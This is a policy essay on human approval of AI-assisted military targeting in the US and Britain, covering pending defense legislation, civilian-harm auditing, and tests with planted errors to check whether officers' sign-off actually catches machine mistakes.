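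Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, as Just Security describes it, sets a different standard. It would ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon could waive the ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if a weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. That standard compares a machine with a person, but to find out whether sign-off adds anything, testers have to compare the software alone with the software and an officer working together.

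None of this was law by late October. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, with a contentious measure on voter identification attached (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats had already blocked their chamber's version on July 14 because of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The vote to take it up was 50 to 46 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), short of the 60 needed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put strong safeguards into the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of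 AI*, 2026). The two chambers usually pass a compromise in December or January, so the provisions could still change or disappear.

### Britain's targeting plans

In June 2025, the British government announced a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The government's stated policy is to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that use AI. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording sets no minimum for the time, information or independence the human must have, so an inspector could not use it to fail a unit.

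In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the British plans, and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Overton runs Action on Armed Violence, a charity that campaigns against such harm. In 2019, the charity obtained ministry figures for the air war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, which listed 4,315 enemy fighters and one civilian as killed or injured.

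Hardly anyone outside the ministry believed British bombs had harmed only one civilian. If the ministry counts civilian deaths the same way once the targeting web is working, its records will show almost no errors, whether or not officers are catching mistakes. Britain could still run planted-error tests, because they don't depend on knowing what happened on the ground.

### Who would investigate the strikes

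The Pentagon reportedly cut most of its civilian harm specialists before the Iran war, leaving one at Central Command, so few people remain to investigate errors after strikes. The rules they worked under are still formally in force, according to Just Security. Kelly's bill would require a civilian harm office. The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's test office by two-thirds, according to Liang, while the Senate committee wants that office to take on testing military AI.

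Four people could do a decent audit in a year. Suppose they sampled 300 of the more than 13,000 targets that US forces hit in Iran by early April and spent 20 hours on each, for a total of 6,000 hours. If they found 15 wrong targets, the error rate in the sample would be 5 percent, and the rate across all the targets would probably be between 3 and 8 percent.

Investigators could not settle every case from satellite pictures and intercepted calls, and they would be unlikely to get into Iran to check. If 60 of the 300 cases remained unresolved, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent, depending on how many of the 60 were errors. The Pentagon would have to publish the 60 separately, because counting them as correct would reward a command for knowing little about what it had hit.

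### Speed, secrecy and cost

The objection about speed is mostly to making approval compulsory. Eric Wesley, a retired Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defense technology company, raise it in *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They imagine an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what a machine has already found. They think approval in these conditions can become a ritual, and that a commander who sets tight limits on area, time and type of target beforehand may exercise better judgment. They still want direct human review for weapons that select people as targets or operate in populated areas.

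They are right that approval protects nobody if it is only a ritual. They also cite a retired general who compared a young soldier, who could qualify as a tank gunner by recognizing 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, with experimental software that recognized about 98.8 percent. But launchers may be rare among the trucks on a real road. If only three of 1,000 trucks are launchers, software that accurate would still flag about 12 of the others by mistake.

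Wesley and Poynton want to judge people and machines by their performance, which is a good argument for planted-error tests. If officers in a realistic test catch no more wrong flags than they would by chance, an army should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It would then have to give them more time and better sources, or set limits that are safe without their approval. The tests would not delay strikes, because they take place in exercises, and a computer can record decision times automatically.

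Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups took the opposite position in a letter to Congress in June. They want an operator to approve every target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. The letter does not specify how much is enough, but a test could help determine that. For example, if officers caught 30 percent of subtle errors in two minutes, 65 percent in 15 minutes and 67 percent in an hour, the results would strongly support giving them 15 minutes but offer little reason to extend that to an hour.

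The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. An enemy who learned that American officers miss most launchers disguised as delivery trucks, or usually refuse strikes near clinics, could exploit that knowledge. This risk justifies classifying the individual cases, but not hiding the overall results from everyone. Inspectors and congressional staff with security clearances could see the cases, and the Pentagon could publish yearly catch rates without describing what officers had missed. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians. If members could ask for only one number, it should probably be the share of subtle planted errors that officers caught. They should probably also ask who wrote the errors, because a unit that writes its own test has a strong incentive to make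 it easy.

Preparing a set of 59 subtle cases would cost less than one Tomahawk cruise missile, which sells for about $2 million. If each case took 40 hours, the set would take 2,360 hours, or about a year and a half of one analyst's time. The testers would need a new set every year or two because officers would talk about the cases afterwards.
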